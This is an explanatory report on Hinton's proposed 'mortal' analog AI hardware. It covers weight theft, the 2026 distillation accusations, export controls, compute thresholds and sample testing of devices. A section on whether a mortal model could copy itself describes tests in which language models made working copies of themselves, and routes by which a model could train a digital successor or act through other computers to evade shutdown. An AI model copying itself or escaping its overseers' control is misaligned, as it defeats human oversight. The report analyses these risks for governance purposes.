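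| Type of model | Where the original is | Who can make another copy | How to update it | What a stolen device gives the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable | The developer's file | Anyone with the file | Send a new file | All the weights, unless encrypted |
| Hard-wired | The maker's file and masks | The maker, or anyone with the masks and a factory | Small adapters, otherwise new chips | A working model, and weights that a microscope might reveal |
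| Physical foundation model (proposed) | The maker's digital design | The maker, with a new correction for each copy | Digital corrections, otherwise a new device | A working model, with a structure that is very hard to read |
| Key-locked | The owner's unencrypted file | The owner, by authorising another chip | Send a new encrypted file | Encrypted weights, or a working model if the chip makes its own key |
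| Mortal | Only in the device | Nobody directly; a new device has to learn | Train each device | A working model, and weights that work poorly elsewhere without measurement or retraining |

The last row describes a model that did all its learning on the device. If a company used a digital model to teach its mortal devices, it still has that model when a device fails, and loses only what the device learned afterwards.

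## Would it stop models from being stolen, leaked or copying themselves?

Mortality would make a copied weight file much less useful, but it would do little to stop someone from imitating the model's answers or stealing its training material. If a company uses an ordinary digital model to teach its devices, a thief can copy that model instead. Hinton did not propose mortality as a defence against theft, so the security arguments about mortal models are mostly inferred from how such devices would work. The evidence about theft and imitation comes from ordinary models.

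### A model that fits in a file

A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. The copy works as well as the original. The owner still has the original, so they may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall a file that may already have spread to many other machines. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA language model with approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly, and they have been available ever since.

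*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels". A thief who takes them gets the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises its method under the same title. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, estimates which attackers could manage each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the 38 methods fall into nine categories, such as running unauthorised code and misusing login details, and that some give access to the training data as well as the weights.

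Recent break-ins suggest that a large model's size gives it little protection from theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and, in another case, went from first access to bulk theft within hours. They were after personal and payment records, not model weights, but a terabyte is the size of the trillion-weight file described above.

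Mortality would make stolen weights much less useful, though it would not prevent the theft itself. A thief who copied a mortal device's stored weights would still have to measure or retrain another device to use them. So would anyone who got the weights because an employee leaked them or a company published them by accident. How much protection this gives depends on how mortal the model is. In the experiments on moving weights between chips, the loss of accuracy ranged from one or two percentage points to about forty. A thief might accept a loss of two points, and even a bad copy could be a useful starting point for retraining.

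### Taking the device

Theft is a much smaller risk for a mortal model than for one stored as a file. Someone who steals a mortal device has a working model, unless the device also has a lock, but they have only one. A thief can run a stolen file on as many computers as they can afford, while a stolen device that produces 10 tokens a second will never produce more. The thief also can't sell copies, and the owner is likely to notice that a piece of hardware is missing.

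The owner may lose more, however, because the thief takes the original device rather than a copy, along with whatever it learned that nobody saved. The criminals in Anthropic's account put stolen data on a public website to press the victim into paying. With a mortal model, extortionists could instead threaten to destroy the only working version, and the owner would have no backup.

A thief could also use a stolen device to train a student model in private, where the device's maker can't limit or record the questions. How useful this is depends on the device's speed. At 10,000 tokens a second, a device could generate the 20 billion tokens that a billion-weight student needs in 23 days, but at 10 tokens a second it would take 63 years. The student could be an ordinary digital model, which the thief could then copy freely.

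### Imitation and the disputes of 2026

A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing anything physical, by training its own model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation, and it is a normal industry practice. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts it as authorised when a company distils its own models or when an open model's licence allows it. The disputes of 2026 were about companies that allegedly distilled models without permission.

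In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the traffic concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

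None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators. Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges between April and June in the letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

Anthropic published much larger numbers in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* lists them for five of the seven companies Anthropic accused:

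| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

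The figure for Alibaba is more than five times the one in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. Either the traffic rose steeply in July or Anthropic had traced more of it to Alibaba by then.

The US government made similar accusations on September 8, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

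Most of the replies came from the Chinese government. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. After the June letter, the same newspaper interviewed Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt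 to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Some of the criticism came from outside the Chinese government and its newspapers. In July, American officials claimed that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, who alleged that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books for training.

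The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Even if the counts of exchanges are right, they don't show how much of a rival's ability came from those exchanges. EconoTimes similarly notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much China's AI sector as a whole has gained from distillation.

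### Would mortality make imitation harder?

Imitation doesn't require copying the teacher's weights, so others could still imitate a mortal model. A company that served one over the internet would face the same problem as Anthropic. Stolen access keys would also work just as well with a mortal model. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's digital keys to an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

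It would be hard for a competitor to imitate a model by training on the output of a single slow device. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba yielded 1,000 tokens (an invented figure). A device producing 10 tokens a second would need about 480 years to generate them. But a competitor could buy 1,900 devices and finish in three months, the length of the alleged campaign. The devices' answers would differ slightly, but that might not matter if the competitor only needs the student model to be good at the task.

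If household devices worked offline, their maker would also be unable to see how people use them. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by its pattern, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and the maker would have no such data to analyse.

Anthropic has since developed defences that limit what other models can learn from its own. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes out before answering. In Anthropic's tests, as reported in 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a student model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The difference measures the value of the full reasoning, not how much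 either student learned from Claude in total. Anthropic also gave up revenue by turning away paying customers who were distilling its models.

Competitors can still obtain the answers that legitimate users receive. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that it remains hard to stop them from buying conversations from third parties. The same would be true of conversations with mortal devices if their owners recorded and sold them.

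Distillation is also how the owner of a mortal model replaces a broken device, so the owner can't make the outputs useless for teaching without losing the ability to replace it. The owner could provide full output probabilities only through a protected connection for authorised teaching, and give everyone else plain text. This would make imitation less efficient, but it would also give attackers a reason to target the protected connection.

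### Stealing the training material

A thief who can't use the weights may be able to repeat the training with the same data, training method and suitable hardware. Mortality protects none of these, and it could leave the data more exposed. The developer of a copyable model can lock the training data away when training ends, but a manufacturer of mortal devices needs the data, or a teacher model's saved outputs, for as long as it makes new devices or replaces broken ones.

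The saved outputs in the earlier example of a billion-weight model took up about 8 terabytes. They are an ordinary digital file that could be used to train a digital student as well as a mortal one, so a thief wouldn't need the manufacturer's analog chips.

Thieves look for technical designs as well as data. In its September report, Anthropic describes a hacking group, which it links to Russian espionage, that stole a complete set of development software for a drone's vision system. The group spent several days taking the system apart and worked out its architecture, hardware components and suppliers. Similar access to a maker of mortal devices could reveal the chip design and the learning method, but not what any one device had learned.

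Mortality could make the most difference when repeating the training costs far more than copying a file. The arithmetic for training the billion-weight digital model in the earlier example takes about 83 kilowatt-hours, which would cost a thief around $20. At the same efficiency, training a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 17 million kilowatt-hours and require a large data centre for months. A small criminal group could run a stolen trillion-weight model on rented computers, but it probably couldn't train a model that size on stolen data. A government or a large company might be able to.

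### Stealing the digital teacher

The protection fails most completely when the mortal devices learned from a digital model, because that model is a file that can be copied. Pooled training gives companies a good reason to use such a teacher. A teacher with a billion 8-bit weights takes up one gigabyte, which a thief could copy over a gigabit connection in eight seconds. Copying its 8 terabytes of saved outputs would take about 18 hours.

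The thief would then have a model at least roughly as good as the devices, since students usually fall somewhat short of their teacher. It would run on standard hardware, and copies of it would need no training. In such a system, mortality protects only the devices themselves and whatever each has learned since leaving the factory.

A mortal fleet could still make the teacher easier to guard. If a company sold a million household robots with ordinary weights, it would be giving a million strangers physical access to the file. Encryption would help, but a thief would need to break it on only one robot. With mortal robots, the file never has to leave the company. Once the company has saved the teacher's outputs, it can stop running the teacher and store it on an encrypted drive with no network connection, whereas an online chatbot's weights have to be on machines that answer questions from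 the public.

The company could go further and delete the teacher. If it kept the teacher's saved outputs, thieves would target those instead. If it deleted those too, new devices could learn only from surviving devices, and errors could build up from one generation to the next. Any complete digital backup would also be useful to a thief, so the company would have to decide how much of its ability to rebuild the model to give up.

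### Releases that nobody can take back

Some developers publish their models' weights. They can later remove them from their own websites, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded them. Anthropic argued in February that unauthorised distillation is more dangerous if the resulting models lack safeguards and their developers publish them, because the capabilities then spread "freely beyond any single government's control".

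Nobody could publish a mortal model this way, because every new device has to be taught. That would slow the spread, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, a billion-weight device took 35 days to learn at 5 watts. If every trained device taught one other at a time, a single device could lead to a million after 20 rounds, or a little under two years. Many students can learn from the same outputs, so if each device taught a thousand at once, it would take two rounds, or 70 days. The supply of suitable chips might then limit the spread more than teaching time.

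A developer could also publish a teacher model's saved outputs. Anyone with the right hardware could then train a device on them, and the developer couldn't recall them, just as it couldn't recall published weights. A mortal model is hard to release by accident, but someone can still deliberately spread what it has learned.

Devices are easier to get rid of than copies of a file. Destroying a mortal device destroys the model on it, unless that model has already trained another device. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous flaw could recall its devices, although many owners would probably ignore the recall. Unlike published weights, devices would also wear out. If 10% failed each year and nobody trained replacements, about 35% would remain after ten years and 12% after twenty.

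### Could a mortal model copy itself?

Some people fear that an advanced AI model might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, where nobody could easily shut it down. In controlled tests, some language models have made working copies of themselves when they had access to their own weights and a suitable computer. A mortal model couldn't do this just by sending a file. Hinton doesn't make this argument in his paper, but it follows from what mortality means.

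The protection is limited because a mortal model could generate lessons to train an ordinary digital model. Training a digital model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens would take a single modern GPU about a week or less, so the main obstacle would be producing the lessons. Copying a file can take seconds, but a slow household device would need decades to produce the lessons. A fast one might need weeks, during which its owner could notice the traffic and disconnect it.

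The student would also only approximate the original, so a model trying to preserve its goals couldn't count on the student sharing them. This is only partly reassuring for people worried about losing control of AI, since a student with different goals could also be dangerous. Once the student existed as a digital file, it could copy itself without any of these difficulties.

A model can also act on the world without leaving its hardware. In the cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, attackers used Claude to help break into organisations in several countries. They did not need Claude's weights to do this. One group's automated system checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, then rewrote and reinstalled it. A mortal model with an internet connection could do similar things through other computers and use other AI models as assistants. Destroying its device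 would stop it from giving new instructions, but would not remove programs it had already started elsewhere.

So a mortal model would be easier to contain than a copyable one mainly when its owner can control its connections as well as its hardware. A model in a hearing aid that can't send data to the internet could neither copy itself nor train a successor. An office assistant with an email account, a budget and permission to rent computers might eventually train one.

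### Cheap devices in more hands

Mortal computation could also make AI spread further. If Hinton's cheap hardware worked for capable models, many more people could own one. A device drawing 5 watts all year would use about 44 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost around $11 at the price assumed above.

People who own the device would be free of the controls that companies apply to online services. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of an attack starting, according to 许's report. A manufacturer can't close an account for a device that works offline, and it may never learn that somebody is planning a crime with one. People who download open weights already have this freedom, but they need a powerful computer to run them, and cheap analog chips would remove much of that barrier.

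Another risk is that a mortal device needs learning circuits to acquire its weights, and if these still work after sale, an owner could use them to train away the safeguards the manufacturer taught it. The manufacturer could disable the circuits before shipping, but the device could then no longer adjust to drift in its components or learn about its surroundings. Hard-wired chips such as the HC1 are somewhat safer in this respect, because an owner can change only a small adapter.

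The severity of this problem depends on how large a model a cheap chip can hold. The largest programmable analog chips store fewer than 100 million weights, far fewer than the models that worry Anthropic and the US agencies have. Cheap digital hardware may create the same problem sooner, since the HC1 chip already holds a language model with 8 billion weights, and anyone who has the chip can run the model without permission.

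## How would rules on chips, computing power and model testing have to change?

The maker of an offline device cannot cut off a user by closing an account, but governments could still regulate the chips inside the device. Policymakers designed compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and computing power it needs, for copyable models in large data centres. Many of its measures, such as operation counts, memory speed and the size of a training run, would be hard to apply to mortal hardware. Each trained model would also be a physical object that officials could register, inspect or seize. No analog chip yet holds enough weights to force regulators to act, but applying today's rules to such chips shows where the rules would fail.

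### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or talent because officials can detect it, measure it and keep people from using it, and because a few firms control its supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100 GPUs, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling, and needs a large building and permits.

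Sastry and colleagues rate computing hardware high on all four properties and trained models much lower on most of them. A mortal device is both at once. The last column of this table is an inference about cheap devices sold to the public:

| | AI computing hardware | Copyable trained model | Cheap mortal device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | High until it is sold, then low |
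| Quantifiability | High | Low | High for the number of devices, low for what they have learned |
| Supply chain concentration | High | High | Unclear |

Detection would become harder more than any other part of enforcement, because the devices would use so little power. Suppose a factory taught a million devices a year, each with a billion weights, and each took 35 days at 5 watts, as in the earlier example. About 96,000 would be learning at any time, and together they would draw about 480 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the GPU cluster's power. Once sold, each would use less electricity than a light bulb.

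A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second if it was in one data centre and had fast enough connections. Five million of the 5-watt devices that Hinton imagined would have that capacity and use 25 megawatts, the same as a GPU cluster of that capacity. The order's definition would cover none of them, because they would be in five million different places. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that digital training would also become harder to detect if developers could train models across many sites or on lower-quality chips.

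Denying people computing power is easiest when they rent it. Most AI developers use chips that belong to cloud companies, which can refuse a customer or cut one off. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, extended its rules to remote use. BIS (2026) presents the change as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. A company that bought its own mortal devices wouldn't need such a data centre. The government would have to stop the devices at the border or at the point of sale, because nobody could cut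 off the owner afterwards.

Looser manufacturing standards could also weaken control over chip supply. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. Their combined share across all generations of chips was 74.3%. A chip that tolerates defects might not need the newest factories, so more companies could make it. However, memristors and other analog memory cells need materials and production steps that ordinary digital chips don't, which might create a new bottleneck.

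### How many operations does an analog chip perform?

US export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, gives the formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times b$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of multiply-adds a second, and $b$ is the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers it multiplies. Doubling MacTOPS gives the usual TOPS rating. A chip falls into the most tightly controlled category at a TPP of 4,800, which it can reach with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits. Lower limits, starting at 1,600, apply to data-centre chips with high performance for their area.

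The controls only partly cover analog chips. The official notes list "in-memory processors" among the covered chips, but the controls apply only to chips with "one or more digital processing units". Most current analog chips have one, such as the digital processor built into TetraMem's MLX300. A chip of the kind Hinton proposed, which kept its signals analog from one layer to the next, might not have one, and could then fall outside the controls if they are read literally.

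The formula also needs a bit length, which a voltage doesn't have. Suppose an analog chip does 100 trillion multiply-adds a second, each with an 8-bit weight and an 8-bit input. Its TPP is 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600. But if the chip splits each weight over four 2-bit components and applies the input one bit at a time, each multiply-add consists of 32 smaller ones whose larger input is 2 bits. Counting the smaller ones gives a TPP of 2 × 3,200 × 2 = 12,800. If noise limits the chip to an effective precision of 4 bits, an official could also reasonably arrive at 800. Of these three results for the same chip, only 12,800 is over the main limit.

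The limit applies to each chip separately, so small chips can also avoid it by working together. If the 200 TOPS that EnCharge claims for its EN100 are 8-bit operations, the chip's TPP is about 1,600. The controls exempt chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which probably includes the EN100, since EnCharge sells it for laptops and workstations. The 16 chips needed to store Hinton's trillion-weight network would have a combined TPP of 25,600. According to CustomsMobile, exporters have to state a shipment's total TPP only when they apply for a licence for chips that are already controlled.

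BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth as a second measurement in January. Exporters can ask for case-by-case approval to send chips to China if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth is a sensible measure for a digital chip because it limits how fast the chip can fetch weights. At 6,500 gigabytes a second, a chip that reads a trillion 8-bit weights for every token can't give a single user more than 6.5 tokens a second. A mortal chip keeps its weights where it uses them, so it could generate tokens much faster without any separate memory.

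Another rule requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is subject to the strictest controls unless they have acceptable evidence that it isn't. A chip counts as advanced if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or if its transistors stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. TetraMem's 12-nanometre chip qualifies, but an analog chip made with older, flat transistors would not. As of January 2025, the acceptable evidence included a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. An analog chip with two memory cells per weight and one transistor per cell could hold almost 15 billion weights and stay under that limit. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS narrowed the acceptable evidence in November 2026.

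Counting operations is even harder for devices that don't multiply in separate steps. In the glass tube that Wright and colleagues propose, weak light from 10,000 inputs reaches 10,000 outputs after passing through a trillion parameters. An official could count $10^8$ multiplications, one for each pair of input and output, or $10^{12}$, one for each parameter. Ulmann and colleagues explain that running time is no better as a measure, because an analog computer can run the same equations faster without doing more work. They recommend measuring the length of the path that the machine's changing state follows. This length has a precise relationship to the number of steps a digital computer would need, but it is hard for a customs officer to check.

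A workable rule for the grids in today's analog chips would multiply the number of weights a chip can store by the number of times per second it can use them all. An independent laboratory could measure the chip's effective precision instead of relying on the manufacturer's published figure. The rule would also need to drop the requirement for a digital processing unit.

### Training thresholds when every device learns separately

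Other laws regulate models according to how much computing power was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations.

The billion-weight device in the earlier example learned from $10^{11}$ tokens, at three multiply-adds per weight for each token. Counting two operations per multiply-add:

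$$10^9 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

The EU threshold is about 17,000 times higher than the number of operations needed to train one device. But a factory that taught a million devices would perform $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations in total, six times the California threshold. Counting this as one training run would overstate the danger from any one device, since teaching the same material to more devices doesn't make each one more capable. If each device counted as a separate run, all of them would fall outside the law, however many there were.

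Training a mortal model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough to pass both thresholds. But Hinton's 5-watt device would need about 16,000 years to perform even $10^{25}$ operations, so no household device would cross either threshold by its own learning. A mortal model that did would have to learn on much faster and more conspicuous hardware.

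Distillation complicates the count because a student can gain much of its ability from a teacher trained with far more computing power. If the teacher was above the threshold, regulators could treat its students as covered too, regardless of how much computing power their own training used. A threshold based on backpropagation would also be too strict for a model trained with Forward-Forward, which needed about three times as many passes through the handwritten digits to reach similar accuracy.

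Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capabilities, even for copyable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that rules should also account for what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

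In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders thought, computers too small to monitor will become dangerous sooner. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Mortal hardware would add to backslashN's worry by making small amounts of computing power cheaper to run and harder to find.

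Kaplan's article also discusses a measure that doesn't involve counting operations. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A regulator could measure this loss on a mortal language model by giving it a standard set of texts, without knowing anything about its chip. But Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Another drawback is that each mortal device would have its own loss.

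### Exporting weights and exporting devices

For a few months, the United States had a rule on exporting the models themselves. In January 2025, BIS created a control, numbered 4E091, on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models that had taken at least $10^{26}$ operations to train. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control and would rescind it.

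Export rules covered weights separately from chips because a file can cross a border without any hardware. A company could obey every chip rule and still send a model to a foreign data centre in a couple of hours. A fully mortal model would close this gap, because its stored weights are of little use without the device. Exporting the model would mean exporting the device, so one licence could cover both.

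Customs officers would have trouble distinguishing a blank chip from one that has spent months learning. The two look the same from the outside, though the trained one could be far more valuable or dangerous. An officer would have to switch the device on and test it, or rely on a sealed record of its training.

Rules that covered only weights would also leave a new gap, because a device in one country can teach a device in another through its outputs, such as a few terabytes of saved data or a series of answers sent over the internet. Controlling these outputs would be much harder than controlling weights, because they are often the same text that ordinary customers pay for. Regulators could limit bulk transfers of full output probabilities, which are more useful for teaching than text alone and which few customers need.

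### Testing devices that all differ

An evaluation of a copyable model applies to every copy that runs with the same settings and safeguards. Mortal devices would need to be tested by sampling, more like other manufactured products.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 300 devices chosen at random and none fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

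$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%$$

A failure rate of 1% may be acceptable for a toaster, but it would mean 10,000 faulty devices in a million. Reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests:

| Devices tested with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Faulty devices per million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
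| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

These figures assume that the test always detects a faulty device. If it catches only half of them, the limit for 300 devices doubles to about 2%. The sample must also cover the whole production run. If all 300 devices come from three batches, and each batch is either all good or all faulty, testing them is only as informative as testing one device from each batch.

Export officials already accept sampling for a simpler purpose. Under BIS's January 2026 policy, an independent laboratory must confirm the performance of chips bound for China, and it can do so by testing a representative sample of a batch. But those chips are meant to be identical, and the laboratory checks specifications such as speed, not what each chip has learned.

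The differences between mortal devices would matter most in borderline cases, as they did in the arrow-sorting chips that Raghav and colleagues tested. A language model's refusals might vary similarly. Suppose a device refuses a dangerous request when an internal score is above zero, and the average score across devices is three standard deviations above zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 1,350 devices in a million would comply. A sample of 300 devices would have a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

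Testers could learn more from the same sample by recording each device's score instead of only whether it refused. A few hundred scores would give a good estimate of the average and the spread, which testers could use to judge whether some untested devices were likely to fail. Testers would need access to each device's internal signals or output probabilities, and their judgment would be wrong if the rare failures had a different cause from the ordinary variation.

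Testing should be practical. A device that produces 10 tokens a second would take about 14 hours to answer a thousand questions at 500 tokens each, and all 300 devices could run at once. Keeping the results up to date would be harder. A mortal device may drift, and if it learns from its owner, it could behave quite differently a year later. Regulators would need to retest devices already in use or limit how much a device can change after approval.

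### Repair, recall and shutdown

The maker of mortal devices could fix a fault by sending them all the same corrective lessons, but each device would have to learn the lessons itself, whereas digital copies could all load one corrected file. For the billion-weight device, a correction of $10^8$ tokens would take about 50 minutes at 5 watts. That time and energy would be manageable, but the results would be less certain. If 0.5% of a million devices didn't learn the correction properly, 5,000 would still have the fault, and the maker wouldn't know which ones.

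Each device could test itself by answering a fixed set of questions after the lesson and reporting the results. This requires a connection to the maker and learning circuits that still work after sale. It also requires a way to verify that lessons come from the maker, since anyone who could send false ones could retrain the whole fleet.

A recall would be slower than an online update, but the maker could measure its progress. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips as one possible tool for regulators. For mortal devices, a registry of chips would also be a registry of trained models. If owners returned 900,000 of a million devices, the maker would know the serial numbers of the 100,000 still missing. Nobody can produce such a list of copies for a model whose weights have been online for a week.

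The company that owns the computers running a cloud model can quickly disconnect it. An offline mortal device would keep working until somebody reached it, unless it had a built-in timer that stopped it when the maker didn't regularly renew its authorisation. The timer would be a digital lock on a mortal model, and a determined owner might remove it.

Destroying a device could also destroy evidence. After an accident involving a copyable model, investigators can take a copy, run it thousands of times and give other copies to the company's lawyers and outside experts. With a mortal model, everyone has to share the original, which may be damaged and may go on changing as they test it. A law on mortal models would need rules for stopping a device's learning and storing the device safely, much as accident investigators secure a flight recorder. Regulators would also have to be more careful about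 ordering a device's destruction, because they couldn't restore the model if they were wrong.

### Would mortal hardware make AI easier to govern?

Controls on chips might limit mortal models more effectively than digital ones, because each mortal model is tied to its device. Sastry and colleagues say that rules on how people use AI are not enough by themselves, partly because a copyable model can spread to computers that nobody is monitoring. A mortal model can't spread without another suitable chip and time to learn. A government that controlled the supply of blank chips would therefore also control the maximum number of mortal models. Controlling the supply of digital chips sets no such limit, since one machine can run any number of different model files in turn.

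This argument works best for large, expensive models. If a trillion-weight mortal model needed a specialised machine the size of a room, and only two factories could build one, regulators could license, test and inspect each machine. With only 50 machines to check, they would not need to rely on a sample. Slow teaching would also give officials months to notice an unlicensed machine before it became capable.

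Mortal hardware would make governance harder if capable models fitted into cheap chips that many factories could make. Regulators would then have little chance of detecting millions of private devices by their power use, and no practical way to test each one. Sastry and colleagues think regulating every use of AI is neither feasible nor desirable, and they expect the chips in phones and similar devices to continue to have many different owners. Their approach depends on the most powerful models needing large data centres. Cheap mortal chips would undermine it only if they could run models powerful enough to be dangerous, and current analog chips are far too small for that.

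Hinton's proposal is closer to the case that would make governance harder, because its main attractions are low power use and loose manufacturing tolerances. The features that would help regulators, such as slow teaching and the lack of a backup, are drawbacks that a manufacturer would try to remove. The obvious way to remove them is to keep a digital teacher, which regulators could treat much like current models. The teacher would probably need a data centre for its training, one evaluation would cover every copy, and existing thresholds could apply to it. Regulators could then put their strictest requirements on the teacher and sample the devices to check how faithfully they had learned from it.
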